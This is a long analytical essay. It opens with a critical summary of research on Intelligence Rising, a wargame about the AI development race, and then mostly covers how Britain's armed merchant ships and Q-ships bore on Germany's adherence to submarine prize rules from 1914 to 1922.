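Role-playing games are much less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they let players do things that those experiments rule out, such as lie, spy, sign treaties and attack each other. Intelligence Rising is one such game, about the race to build advanced AI. Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and a large technology company from each country. Each turn, they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep either secret. The race ends with "radically transformative AI", defined as AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

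*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

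Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when one did, usually at least one party with a strong research programme defected. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves, and players rarely prioritised audits of AI companies.

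In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a chance to delay to the team about to deploy the final system. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Some players paused earlier, before anyone had reached that level of AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often prevented a catastrophe within the game.

The paper doesn't report how many agreements were made or how many broke down, so the games give no rate of defection. The account rests on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions. The games are better evidence of how people reason. They show that people who know the subject, and who often worry about AI risk themselves, can find it natural to break a safety agreement when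 playing the role of a competitor.

The games' structure may explain part of this. Deployment usually came in the final turn, when the other teams could no longer respond by withdrawing cooperation. Laboratory games with a known last round have the same problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation in that round always drops close to zero. Real developers would be in a similar position if they believed the next system would settle the contest for good.

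## How Britain used the prize rules against German submarines, 1914–1918

The first time a German submarine sank a merchant ship, it roughly followed the law. On 20 October 1914, U-17 stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off the coast of Norway. A boarding party ordered the crew into the lifeboats and opened the ship's valves to sink her, and the submarine then towed the boats towards land. Six days later, another submarine torpedoed the French steamer *Amiral Ganteaume* in the Channel without warning, with two thousand refugees aboard. Spring Rice, the British ambassador in Washington, later cited this attack in *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State* to dispute Germany's claim that British interference with food supplies had forced it to start attacking ships without warning.

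German captains were therefore already behaving in different ways before Britain had armed many ships or sent out a successful decoy.

### Guns, false flags and orders to ram

*The Merchant Navy, Volume 3* (Hurd, 1929), part of the British official history, reports that the few merchant ships Britain armed before the war each carried two guns at the stern. A stern gun suits a ship that is running away. When the masters of meat ships asked for guns at the bow, the admiral in charge replied, "We want the beef that you are carrying." Guns were scarce, so dockyards moved them from ship to ship as the ships entered and left the most dangerous waters. The number of British merchant ships with guns reached 1,749 by September 1916 and 4,203 by the end of the war.

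On 10 February 1915, six days after Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, told merchant captains never to surrender tamely to a submarine. If one surfaced close ahead with obvious hostile intent, they were to steer straight for it at full speed to make it dive. Later that month, it told captains of armed ships to fire on a submarine that was plainly chasing them by day, even if it had not yet fired. A submarine that approached on the surface to stop and search a ship, as the prize rules required, could now expect an armed ship to fire first.

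The German ambassador in Washington also alleged, in *The German Ambassador (Bernstorff) to the Secretary of State*, that the Admiralty had secretly told all British merchant ships to fly neutral flags and cover up their names and home ports. He warned that this could put real neutrals in great danger. The law of naval war let a ship fly false colours to escape capture, but every British ship that did so made a neutral flag a less reliable sign of a neutral ship.

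Britain limited these disguises for a time. In October 1915, the Admiralty forbade armed merchant ships to pass themselves off as neutrals, and until December 1916 it also forbade them to hide their guns. Submarine commanders could therefore identify an armed merchant ship by the gun at its stern, but a ship with no visible gun could still be a decoy. On 1 January 1917, after Germany had announced that it would sink armed ships on sight, the Admiralty told ships to hide their guns behind screens that looked like part of a deckhouse. This order did little further damage to the prize rules, because a month later Germany stopped distinguishing between armed and unarmed ships.

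Orders to resist also put merchant captains at risk. On 28 March 1915, U-33 signalled the British railway steamer *Brussels* to stop. Her captain, Charles Fryatt, steered at the submarine and forced it to dive, and the Admiralty gave him a gold watch for it. German warships captured the *Brussels* in June 1916 (on the 23rd, according to the Royal Navy's Naval Staff). A German court martial at Bruges condemned Fryatt as a *franc-tireur*, a civilian who fights, and a firing squad shot him on 27 July.

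The court's reasoning resembled that of Georg Schramm, a legal adviser to the German navy and one of the two German jurists whom Higgins had opposed. Schramm had argued that merchant crews who resisted capture should face the captor's criminal law, as civilians who fought an army did on land. But his view wasn't settled law even in Germany. Hans Wehberg, a German international lawyer, wrote during the war that resistance did not affect how the captor should treat an enemy merchant crew. Under Germany's own prize regulations, the crew of an armed ship that resisted capture were to become prisoners of war. Fryatt's defenders could add that he had good reason to expect an attack, because Germany had announced in February 1915 that it would sink British ships without warning.

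### Did a gun change a ship's status?

Britain argued that an armed merchant ship was still a merchant ship if it used its gun only in self-defence. Higgins traced the practice of arming merchant ships to an English proclamation of 1625. During the Napoleonic Wars, British, French and American courts recognised a belligerent merchant ship's right to defend itself. In 1899, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that arms carried only for a ship's defence were not contraband, and quoted a French jurist who held that a ship is armed for war only if it is armed to attack.

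Germany came to base its case more on the Admiralty's orders, which its submarines had found aboard a captured British ship, than on the claim that merchant ships had no right to resist. It argued that a ship with standing orders to fire first was doing a warship's job and should be treated as one. In February 1916 it announced that it would treat armed merchant ships as belligerents, and it listed nineteen cases in which it said merchant ships had attacked submarines (U.S. Office of the Historian, *German memorandum of February 10, 1916*). A second memorandum, which the American ambassador in Berlin reported in January 1917, also cited French ships (*The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*).

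Britain had the stronger argument from precedent, but most of its precedents came from the age of sail, when a merchant ship's few guns were little threat to the warship that stopped it. Germany had a reasonable case against merchant ships that fired before a submarine had done anything hostile, but it extended that case to every armed merchant ship, whatever the ship had done. Germany's threat to sink ships without warning also made it more reasonable for them to fire early.

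The United States wavered over whether merchant ships should carry guns. In a 1914 circular, which *Status of Armed Merchant Vessels* discusses, it accepted that a merchant ship could carry guns solely for defence without becoming a warship. In a proposal of 18 January 1916, published by the Office of the Historian, it suggested that submarines follow the prize rules in exchange for merchant ships giving up their guns. This would have removed much of the danger submarines faced in complying. The Allies declined in March, and the United States went back to requiring conclusive evidence that an armed ship intended to attack.

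When the United States began arming its own ships in March 1917, its rules went further than the circular. Hurd reports that, inside the German war zone, American gunners could fire on any German submarine that came within 4,000 yards of their ship's route. Germany was by then sinking ships there without warning, so if gunners waited for a hostile act, the first one could be a torpedo.

### How a Q-ship worked

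On 26 November 1914, Winston Churchill ordered the navy to fit out a steamer with two hidden guns to catch a submarine that was sinking ships off Le Havre. The Western Front Association's *Pantomime at Sea* reproduces his telegram, in which he wrote, "If the submarine stops her she should endeavour to sink her by gunfire."

The best Q-ships were small, shabby tramp steamers, because a submarine commander might torpedo a large ship but would probably rather use his gun on a small one. *Q-Ships of the Great War* (Coder, 2000) reports that a typical crew numbered 70 to 100, far more than a merchant ship needed, and that the extra men moved about below deck through trapdoors. The Admiralty gave crews money for second-hand clothes and banned navy-issue flannel underwear, which might have given them away on a washing line. Many captains packed their holds with timber or empty barrels so that the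 ship would stay afloat after a torpedo hit.

An attack usually went as follows:

1. The Q-ship sailed alone on an ordinary trade route, often under the name and colours of a real ship of similar size.
2. When a submarine appeared, she pretended to flee but gradually slowed down. Once it opened fire, she stopped.
3. Part of the crew, called the panic party, scrambled into the lifeboats with as much confusion as possible. One crew took a stuffed parrot in a cage. Some left a man behind to shout until the boats came back for him.
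4. The captain and gunners stayed hidden and silent, sometimes under shellfire, while the submarine came closer.
5. At the captain's signal, they dropped the false sides that hid the guns, raised the Royal Navy's White Ensign and fired. A warship could approach under false colours but had to show its own before attacking.

A submarine could survive damage to its conning tower, so the gunners needed to hit the hull. Most of the hull was underwater, so they had to let the submarine come very close. On 24 July 1915, the *Prince Charles*, a small coal ship, became the first Q-ship to sink a submarine by herself. U-36's crew were about to board a Danish steamer when they saw her and turned to attack. They fired from about 600 yards, and the *Prince Charles* scored her first direct hit from 300. The British took the fifteen German survivors prisoner.

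The Royal Navy also used trawlers as bait, each towing a submerged British submarine to which it was linked by telephone. These pairs sank U-40 and U-23 in the summer of 1915, although the tow cable jammed in the first attack and the British nearly lost their own submarine as a result.

### The *Baralong* affair

On 19 August 1915, U-27 stopped the British freighter *Nicosian*, which was carrying mules for the army, and let her crew take to the lifeboats. The submarine was shelling the freighter when the Q-ship *Baralong* arrived under an American flag, signalling that she had come to save lives. The *Baralong*'s commander, Godfrey Herbert, steered behind the *Nicosian*, out of the submarine's sight. As U-27 came round the *Nicosian*'s bow, the *Baralong* hauled down the American flag, raised the White Ensign and fired 34 shells, sinking the submarine within minutes.

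About a dozen Germans survived the sinking and swam towards the *Nicosian*. Herbert ordered his men to shoot at them in the water and as they climbed her side. Several got aboard, and the marines he sent after them killed all those they found. According to some witnesses, the submarine's commander, Bernd Wegener, had his hands raised in surrender when a marine shot him. Herbert reported that he had feared the Germans would scuttle the *Nicosian*, but that fear can't justify killing men who were trying to surrender. His crew had seen the bodies of *Lusitania* passengers laid out on the quay at Queenstown in Ireland, and earlier that same day a submarine had sunk another liner, the *Arabic*.

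Hurd seems to describe the same encounter in his official history, but he leaves out the killings. The *Nicosian*'s captain had mounted a dummy wooden gun, which made the submarine keep its distance for half an hour. Hurd writes that this gave "another friendly vessel" time to arrive.

The Admiralty tried to keep the affair secret, but Americans who had been aboard the *Nicosian* told the newspapers when they got home. In December, Germany sent Britain the sworn statements of six American witnesses and demanded that it try Herbert and his crew for murder. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, offered to put the case before a tribunal of American naval officers if it also examined three German attacks from the same two days: the sinking of the *Arabic*, an attack on a British submarine stranded on the Danish coast, and gunfire at the crew of a steamer after they had abandoned ship. Germany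 refused and threatened reprisals. Neither government punished anyone for the killings.

On 24 September, the *Baralong*, under a new commander, sank U-41 while the submarine was attacking another steamer. The Germans said that the *Baralong* had fired under the American flag and then run down a lifeboat carrying survivors. The British denied running down the lifeboat, and this time the only witnesses were British and German sailors.

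Coder argues that the first affair hardened submarine commanders' attitudes, which seems likely. They learned from it that decoys existed, that an American flag might hide one, and that the British might kill them if they tried to surrender. In the earlier model of a single encounter, this raises L, the loss from surfacing beside a dangerous ship. But the effect is hard to see in what commanders did next, because within weeks Germany restricted its submarines in response to American protests, and few attacked ships near Britain that winter.

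U-36, U-27 and U-41 had all surfaced and were stopping merchant ships, more or less as the rules required, when Q-ships sank them.

### What the decoys achieved

Nobody knows exactly how many Q-ships there were, because the navy kept them secret and many served for only a few months. *World War 1 at Sea*, a compilation on a naval history website, counts about 193, of which 38 were lost, some of them after returning to other duties. Other counts go as high as 366 Q-ships and 61 losses. The last column below covers only the larger converted merchant ships, not small craft or naval escorts.

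| Year | Q-ships entering service | Submarines sunk | Larger converted ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1915 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 1916 | 41 | 3 | 2 |
| 1917 | 95 | 6 | 12 |
| 1918 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 193 | 15 | 17 |

The total of 15 submarines includes the two that trawlers sank with the help of British submarines. Without those two, the total is 13, which fits Coder's estimate of fewer than 14 successes in more than 70 fights. Four further claims are doubtful, and mines probably sank at least two of the submarines involved.

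The decoys' effectiveness fell even more sharply than the table suggests. Germany had about 30 operational submarines when its first campaign began in February 1915, and 105 two years later (Abbatiello 2016, *Atlantic U-boat Campaign*). Far more decoys were at sea in 1917, with far more targets, but they sank no more submarines than in 1915. Their last confirmed success came in August 1917. In October 1918, the Q-ship *Cymric* sank a British submarine, J6, by mistake.

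Submarine commanders learned how the trick worked, and by 1917 many torpedoed ships without surfacing. Some first circled a suspicious ship underwater, looking through the periscope for hinges and false panels. Others shelled from long range, or approached from straight ahead or behind, where the hidden guns were hard to aim.

Some Q-ship captains responded by steering into the path of torpedoes, hoping that the submarine would surface to finish off what looked like a crippled ship. Gordon Campbell, the most successful of them, sank three submarines, but his fight with UC-71 in August 1917 shows how difficult it had become to trap one. The submarine shelled his ship, the *Dunraven*, from a distance and set her stern on fire, while men stayed hidden close to the flames. An explosion then threw a gun and its crew into the air and revealed that she was armed. UC-71 dived, torpedoed her, surfaced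 to shell her again and dived once more. Campbell fired two torpedoes at the submarine and missed, and the *Dunraven* sank while being towed.

### Armed and unarmed ships compared

Openly armed merchant ships did much better than Q-ships, if the aim was to save cargoes and not to sink submarines. Hurd gives these figures for submarine attacks between 1 January 1916 and 25 January 1917:

| | Armed ships | Unarmed ships |
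|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 310 | 302 |
| Sunk by torpedo without warning | 62 | 30 |
| Sunk by gunfire, bombs or similar means | 12 | 205 |
| Escaped | 236 (76%) | 67 (22%) |

Arming a ship seems to have changed both its chances of escape and how submarines attacked it. Of the armed ships that submarines sank, 84% were torpedoed without warning, compared with 13% of the unarmed ones. Among all ships attacked, 20% of armed ships and 10% of unarmed ones were torpedoed without warning, but armed ships were so much less likely to be sunk by gunfire that they were still far more likely to escape.

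The figures don't prove that guns caused the whole difference. The navy may have armed faster or more valuable ships first. Armed crews may also have reported more attacks, perhaps because they fired at things that weren't submarines, and each false alarm would count as an escape. But because guns were scarce, the navy moved them to the ships in the most dangerous waters, which would make armed ships look worse.

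Reporting errors alone can't explain why armed ships escaped more often than unarmed ones. If half of the armed ships' escapes were false alarms, their escape rate would still be 61%. It would fall to the unarmed ships' 22% only if more than nine in ten of the escapes were false alarms. Differences in speed are harder to rule out, because Hurd's figures don't separate fast ships from slow ones.

Across both groups, 30% of the sinkings were by torpedo without warning. The other 70% weren't necessarily lawful, since a submarine could open fire without warning or leave a crew in open boats far from land. No percentage is available for the year before May 1916, but a navy minister told Parliament that submarines had torpedoed 37 unarmed British merchant ships without warning since the sinking of the *Lusitania* (Hansard, 1916). By September 1917, Hurd writes, submarines "almost invariably torpedoed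 at sight".

Guns were much less useful against that kind of attack. On the morning of 8 April 1917, according to the Naval Staff, a submarine shelled the armed steamer *Carmarthenshire* from 7,000 yards, but the steamer fired back, sped up and escaped. Hours later, the same submarine torpedoed another armed steamer, the *Umvoti*, before it could use its gun.

### Were the decoys worth it?

Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière's career is the best evidence that the prize rules could still work for a submarine. He sank almost 200 ships, more than any other submarine commander in history, mostly with his deck gun after stopping them and letting their crews leave. On one Mediterranean patrol in the summer of 1916, he sank 54 ships and used only four torpedoes. He torpedoed troopships without warning, but the rules didn't protect those.

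Arnauld's record shows that surfacing wasn't suicidal everywhere, even in 1916. But he was an exceptional commander with a skilled gun crew, and he achieved most of it in the Mediterranean, far from the Q-ships' main hunting grounds, so an average commander might not have been able to do the same off Ireland.

Hurd's figures give a rough estimate of the danger near the end of that year. Over the thirteen months they cover, submarines sank 217 British ships by gunfire, bombs or similar means, and decoys sank four submarines. That is one submarine lost for every 54 such sinkings, or a risk of a little under 2% each time. The true risk was lower, because submarines also sank many Allied and neutral ships this way. But a commander who took a 2% risk 40 times would have had less than an even chance of surviving, so even a rare decoy could give him good reason to stay underwater.

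Defenders of the Q-ships say that, besides sinking submarines, they damaged others, made commanders hesitate before attacking, and pushed them to use up their torpedoes and go home early. Critics reply that the Q-ships put genuine merchant crews in more danger, since those crews had a better chance of reaching the lifeboats if a submarine surfaced before attacking. Coder reports both views and points out that nobody can count the attacks that fear of a decoy prevented.

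Decoys probably did less to drive submarines underwater than visible guns did. By the end of 1916, Britain had put into service more than 70 Q-ships, decoys made to look unarmed. If fear of decoys had been the main reason for attacking without warning, submarines should have torpedoed many apparently unarmed ships without warning, but only 13% of the unarmed ships they sank were attacked that way. German orders to give warning may explain part of this. The decoys were probably worth using in 1915, when Britain had few other weapons against submarines. By 1917, decoys were being lost faster than they sank submarines, and convoys did far more to protect merchant crews.

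## Why Germany abandoned the prize rules in 1915 and again in 1917

A submarine commander could decide for himself whether to surface beside a suspicious steamer, but only the Kaiser and his advisers could release the whole navy from the prize rules. They left an unusually full record of their reasons. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects memoirs by several of them, along with the report of a parliamentary inquiry that examined the government's files in 1919 and 1920. The memoirs should be read with some caution because these men wrote after Germany's defeat and had reputations to defend.

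Germany changed course five times:

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1915 | Destroy enemy merchant ships around Britain, with no promise of safety for the people aboard | Kaiser, chancellor and chief of the naval staff | The British blockade |
| August to October 1915 | Spare passenger liners unless they flee or resist | Kaiser and chancellor, with the army chief's support | Avoiding war with the United States |
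| February 1916 | Sink armed enemy merchant ships without warning | Government and military leaders together | British orders telling armed ships to attack submarines |
| May 1916 | Return to the prize rules everywhere | Kaiser and chancellor, against the army chief's advice | An American threat to break off relations |
| January 1917 | Sink all ships in the blockaded zones without warning from 1 February | Kaiser, army command and naval staff; the chancellor gave way | Forcing Britain to make peace by August |

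### The war zone of 1915

Early in the war, the commander of Germany's submarine flotillas proposed an all-out attack on British trade. Hugo von Pohl, the chief of the naval staff, vetoed it as a crude violation of maritime law, according to the Naval Submarine League, but later changed his mind. In December 1914 the navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, raised the possibility of such a campaign in an interview with an American journalist. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, complained that Tirpitz hadn't consulted him and that the interview had convinced the German public that the navy had an infallible weapon.

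Pohl proclaimed the war zone on 4 February 1915 with Bethmann's support, although Tirpitz objected that it was premature (introduction to *German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain, 4 February 1915*, 1915). The government argued mainly that Britain was illegally starving Germany by stopping neutral trade, and that the neutrals had done little more than protest. Germany told its submarines to spare neutral ships, but warned that mistakes were likely because Britain had ordered its own ships to fly neutral flags.

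Karau describes the 1915 campaign as a response to guns, Q-ships and false flags, with the blockade as its justification. The dates fit this account poorly. No Q-ship had yet sunk a submarine, and the Admiralty ordered ships to steer at submarines only after the German proclamation. Germany dated the British order to fly false flags to 31 January, but Karl Helfferich, who joined the government as treasury secretary the next day, found the proclamation already drafted.

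The danger of surfacing shaped the orders commanders received. A memorandum to them, quoted by the Naval Submarine League, read, "The first consideration is the safety of the U-boat." They were to avoid surfacing to examine ships, because they might be attacked by surprise and because a neutral flag didn't prove that a ship was neutral. British deception therefore made the campaign more dangerous for neutrals, even if it didn't cause the campaign.

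Tirpitz and the naval staff told the Kaiser that Britain would give in within six weeks. By Bethmann's count, Germany had 21 submarines for the campaign. In a note on 10 February, the United States had already warned Germany to consider what would happen if it destroyed an American ship or killed American citizens (reproduced in Teaching American History, *Strict Accountability*, 1915).

Later that month, Washington suggested a bargain. Submarines would attack merchant ships only to enforce the right to stop and search them, while Britain would stop its ships from using neutral flags and let food through to German civilians under American supervision. Germany broadly accepted but also asked for raw materials. Britain refused in March, saying Germany hadn't fully accepted a further proposal to limit sea mines. Germany's answer suggests it was partly using the campaign to bargain over the blockade.

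The sinking of the *Lusitania* on 7 May killed 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. Over the summer, Germany secretly ordered its submarines to sink liners only after warning them and rescuing the people aboard. A submarine nevertheless torpedoed the *Arabic* without warning on 19 August, killing three Americans. The submarine's commander said he had thought the liner was about to ram him, which was plausible given the Admiralty's orders. Berlin still kept its restrictions. It disavowed the attack, offered compensation and told Washington in October that its orders now made a repetition impossible.

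Erich von Falkenhayn, the army chief, supported these limits because he thought Germany couldn't cope with another enemy. Tirpitz offered to resign twice, and the Kaiser refused both times. Tirpitz argued in his memoirs (*Alfred von Tirpitz on German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain*, 1919) that the declaration had been premature but that Germany should have treated it as final once it was made.

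### Lansing's proposal and the campaign of early 1916

In January 1916, Robert Lansing proposed on behalf of the United States that merchant ships give up their guns and submarines obey the prize rules in return. The Office of the Historian's *Neutral rights* calls this a modus vivendi, or working arrangement. Lansing reasoned that any gun on a merchant ship was in effect an offensive weapon, because submarines were so weak on the surface that even a light gun gave the ship the advantage. He said the United States was seriously considering treating armed merchant ships as auxiliary cruisers. They would then have lost a merchant ship's privileges in American ports, and the United States could hardly have objected if submarines sank them without warning.

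The proposal directly addressed the Allies' ability to exploit German compliance, but it required much more of the Allies than of Germany. Helfferich expected them to refuse, because disarmament would have made submarine attacks almost risk-free and much more effective. The Allies would also have had to trust a German promise that could be withdrawn faster than they could reinstall thousands of guns. Britain rejected the plan on 23 March as contrary to international law.

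By then Lansing's threat had lost its force. In February, before the Allies had answered, Germany announced that it would sink armed merchant ships without warning. President Woodrow Wilson replied in a public letter that he would not accept any reduction in Americans' rights at sea. The Senate then voted 68 to 14 to shelve a resolution meant to keep Americans off armed ships. Once the US government was defending the right to travel on these ships, the Allies had little reason to disarm them.

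Abbatiello describes the campaign that began on 1 March as unrestricted, except that submarines had orders to spare liners. Helfferich describes it as a campaign against armed enemy ships, but he suspected that the navy really wanted to attack everything. He also doubted that commanders could reliably see a gun through a periscope. If they couldn't, permission to attack armed ships would also endanger unarmed ones.

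The navy wanted a completely unrestricted campaign, which it now predicted would defeat Britain within six months, and Falkenhayn now supported it. Bethmann asked for the figures. The naval staff planned to keep four submarines on station off Britain, each with nine torpedoes. It expected these 36 torpedoes to sink 25 ships averaging 4,000 tons every fortnight, or 200,000 tons a month. Other submarines and mines would add to this, but Bethmann thought it far too little to defeat Britain, which could build new ships and use German ones stranded in neutral ports. The Kaiser agreed with him on 4 March, and Tirpitz resigned soon afterwards.

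### The *Sussex* and the return to the prize rules

On 24 March 1916, a submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, an unarmed Channel passenger ship, without warning. At least 50 people died, and several Americans were injured. The commander reported that he had attacked a minelayer. In April, Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations unless Germany immediately abandoned its methods of attacking passenger and cargo ships.

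At the meetings in Berlin that followed, the new navy minister, Eduard von Capelle, argued that returning to the prize rules wouldn't greatly reduce sinkings. He said that surfaced submarines already did most of the damage with their guns, and that newer boats would be larger and better armed. His argument is evidence against the idea that British guns and decoys had made the rules unworkable. But Capelle was a political ally of Bethmann's, and Henning von Holtzendorff, now chief of the naval staff, disagreed with him.

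Falkenhayn objected for a different reason. He said that stopping the submarine campaign would give Britain a respite and force him to give up his attack on Verdun. The Kaiser told Bethmann that the choice was between America and Verdun, but then decided that Germany must avoid a break with the United States. On 4 May, Germany promised not to sink merchant ships without warning them and saving the people aboard, unless the ships fled or resisted.

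Germany reserved the right to reconsider if the United States couldn't make Britain obey the law as well. Washington rejected this condition, replying that Germany's duty to respect American rights didn't depend on how any other government behaved.

Reinhard Scheer, the commander of the main German fleet, was disgusted by the decision and recalled his submarines to work with his warships. Sinkings in all waters fell from 225,000 tons in April to 101,000 in June. Some of the apparent compliance around Britain was therefore an absence of attacks. In the Mediterranean, submarines continued to sink merchant ships under the prize rules.

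In October the naval staff sent submarines back to attack trade around Britain, still under the prize rules, although British defences had improved. Sinkings rose to 394,000 tons that month and 416,000 in December. Not every commander obeyed the rules, and Germany had many more submarines than in the spring. Even so, submarines did great damage without official permission to sink merchant ships on sight.

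### Holtzendorff's memorandum

On 22 December 1916, Holtzendorff sent the army command his case for unrestricted warfare. Holtzendorff (1916), in *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff*, estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied, including 3 million tons of neutral ships. He expected unrestricted warfare to sink 600,000 tons a month and to frighten away two fifths of the neutral shipping. He compared this with a limited campaign in which submarines could sink armed ships without warning but otherwise kept to the prize rules:

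| Loss after five months | Unrestricted campaign | Limited campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | 1.2 million tons | Not counted |
| Share of Britain's supply shipping | 39% | About 18% |

He thought Britain couldn't survive the larger loss. Poor harvests in North America would force Britain to fetch grain from Argentina, India and Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. Germany therefore had to begin by 1 February and finish before the next harvest, in August. "England will be forced to sue for peace within five months", he wrote.

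More than half of the unrestricted campaign's advantage came from frightening neutrals, not from sinking more ships. Holtzendorff wanted the campaign to start the moment Germany announced it, so that neutrals would have no time to prepare. He therefore expected it to work partly through the same deaths that made unrestricted warfare so offensive to neutral governments.

Holtzendorff thought Germany should make every effort to avoid war with the United States, short of giving up a weapon that promised victory. He argued that American entry would add hardly any shipping in time, and that few troops could cross the Atlantic without ships. General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army command with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, recalled the navy's estimate that each soldier would need five tons of shipping. A million men would need five million tons, which the Allies couldn't spare. Ludendorff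 didn't take the five-month forecast literally, but he expected a decisive effect within a year.

Helfferich, by now deputy chancellor, sat up overnight to write a rebuttal. He calculated that if Americans ate 10% less grain, they could free 1.7 million tons for Britain, enough to last three months. By bringing the United States into the war, the campaign might leave Britain with more bread. He had already warned the Reichstag, the German parliament, that the Allies were supplying some 400,000 troops at Salonika by sea despite German submarines, so America could send an army to France. He said Germany would be lost if the gamble failed.

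The submarines met Holtzendorff's target. According to the German figures Abbatiello gives, they sank 3.26 million tons from February to June 1917, an average of about 650,000 a month, with a peak of 860,334 in April. These figures include ships that weren't trading with Britain, but the main error was expecting the losses to make Britain ask for peace. Instead, Britain took over neutral shipping, organised its supplies and, from late April, began to use convoys. The United States declared war on 6 April, and although its army took another year to become a major force in France, submarines failed to stop it from getting there.

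### Exploitation, reprisal or calculation?

If Germany abandoned the prize rules because Britain exploited them, it should have done so as armed merchant ships and decoys spread, and returned to the rules only when surfacing became safer for submarines. This explanation best fits the February 1916 decision on armed ships. It fits the February 1915 decision poorly, because the main British countermeasures came later, and it doesn't explain either of Germany's returns to restraint.

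Reprisal explains Germany's decision in February 1915 much better. Germany complained chiefly about the blockade and was willing to restrict its submarines if Britain let supplies through. But if Germany was acting in reprisal, it should have stopped only when Britain gave way. Instead, it restrained its submarines in 1915 and again in May 1916 without winning any relaxation of the blockade. In July 1916, Britain and France announced that they no longer considered themselves bound by the London Declaration, yet Germany kept its promise to Washington for another six months.

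The third explanation is that German leaders weighed the expected military gain against the risk of provoking neutrals, above all the United States. This fits both returns to restraint. It also explains why Hindenburg and Ludendorff told Holtzendorff to wait when he asked for unrestricted warfare on 31 August 1916. Romania had just joined the Allies, and Germany had no troops to spare if other neutrals followed. By January 1917, Germany had defeated Romania and had 105 operational submarines, up from 52 in March 1916.

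Calculation explains the campaign of early 1916 less well. Attacking only armed ships couldn't defeat Britain, but it still risked war with America. The theory is also easy to fit to almost any decision afterwards. And the calculations were often poor, with one closer to wishful thinking in forecasting that 21 submarines would defeat Britain in six weeks.

Politics also affected whose calculation prevailed. In October 1916 the Centre Party, which held the balance in the Reichstag, promised to support unrestricted warfare if the army command asked for it. Bethmann could no longer expect parliament to back him against Hindenburg and Ludendorff, who were national heroes. When he reached headquarters on 9 January 1917, the naval staff and the army command had already agreed on the campaign and won over the Kaiser. Bethmann gave way because he had no promising peace negotiations to offer as an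 alternative.

The months after the *Sussex* are the best test of the three explanations. British merchant ships were still armed, in growing numbers, and the blockade was still in place. But the United States, the most powerful neutral, had now explicitly threatened Germany with consequences for breaking the rules. As in the earlier model of a single encounter, that threat outweighed the growing danger of following them. The model assumes that a submarine will attack either within the rules or outside them, but Scheer's reaction shows that a navy that finds the rules too dangerous can also stop attacking.

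British exploitation of the rules still mattered because it reduced what submarines could achieve while following them. Holtzendorff expected the further arming of merchant ships to reduce sinkings. If merchant ships had all been unarmed, a lawful campaign might have promised enough damage to weaken his case for an unlawful one. But he also wrote that permission to sink armed ships on sight would probably only offset that drop, and he did not think that removing the danger from British guns would win the war.

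The generals seem to have agreed. In late December they demanded an immediate announcement that submarines would sink armed ships without warning, then dropped the demand after a short discussion. Helfferich thought they cared little about this intermediate step and wanted unrestricted warfare. On 10 January, the day after the Kaiser approved unrestricted warfare, Germany gave Washington its second memorandum on armed ships (Office of the Historian, *German memorandum, submitted January 10, on the treatment of armed merchant ships*). Gerard reported that the memorandum invoked Lansing's own proposal. By then Germany could use the argument about armed ships only to justify a decision it had already made for other reasons.

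American enforcement kept Germany to the prize rules for about eight months after the *Sussex* promise, but it had two weaknesses. First, the United States couldn't put similar pressure on Britain. Wilson's adviser Edward House told the German ambassador that the president couldn't force Britain to obey the law, because the American public wouldn't accept the damage to trade. German leaders therefore saw themselves as keeping a rule for the benefit of a country that was supplying their enemies. Second, the threat of war deterred Germany only while its leaders thought war with America would be worse than continuing without unrestricted submarine warfare, and Hindenburg and Ludendorff no longer thought so.

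On 28 January 1917, the German government learned that Wilson was willing to try again to arrange peace talks. Bethmann sent him Germany's terms and offered to stop the new submarine campaign as soon as there was a promising basis for negotiations. He didn't postpone it, because the navy said the submarines had already left and it couldn't reach most of them. The parliamentary inquiry later doubted this, but concluded that nobody in Berlin would have had the power to call off the campaign anyway. Wilson broke off diplomatic relations with Germany on 3 February.

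## The rules restored by treaty and abandoned again, 1922–1945

Three years after Germany's defeat, the five main naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets, and Britain proposed abolishing the submarine. Britain had lost millions of tons of shipping to submarines, but Lord Lee, speaking for Britain, denied any selfish motive and called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy". France, Italy, Japan and the United States condemned what Germany had done but wanted to keep their submarines. Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* quotes advisers to the American delegation who thought the public would bring down any administration that tried to wage unlimited submarine warfare.

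Instead, the powers agreed to restrict how submarines could be used. Their *Treaty relating to the Use of Submarines and Noxious Gases in Warfare* (1922) restated the prize rules and added that if a submarine couldn't follow them, it had to let the merchant ship go. Anyone who broke the rules, even on a superior's orders, could be tried as if for piracy in any country that caught him. The signatories also recognised "the practical impossibility of using submarines as commerce destroyers" without breaking the rules, and promised each other not to use them for that purpose.

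That promise would have removed the disadvantage of compliance that rivals could exploit. A submarine that leaves merchant ships alone doesn't need to surface beside them, so it doesn't matter whether they have guns. Navies would still have given up a way of attacking trade. That loss was fixed, but it would have fallen mainly on weaker navies, which had few other ways of attacking a strong sea power's trade. The treaty needed all five ratifications, and it never took effect because France refused to ratify it.

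### What the treaties left open

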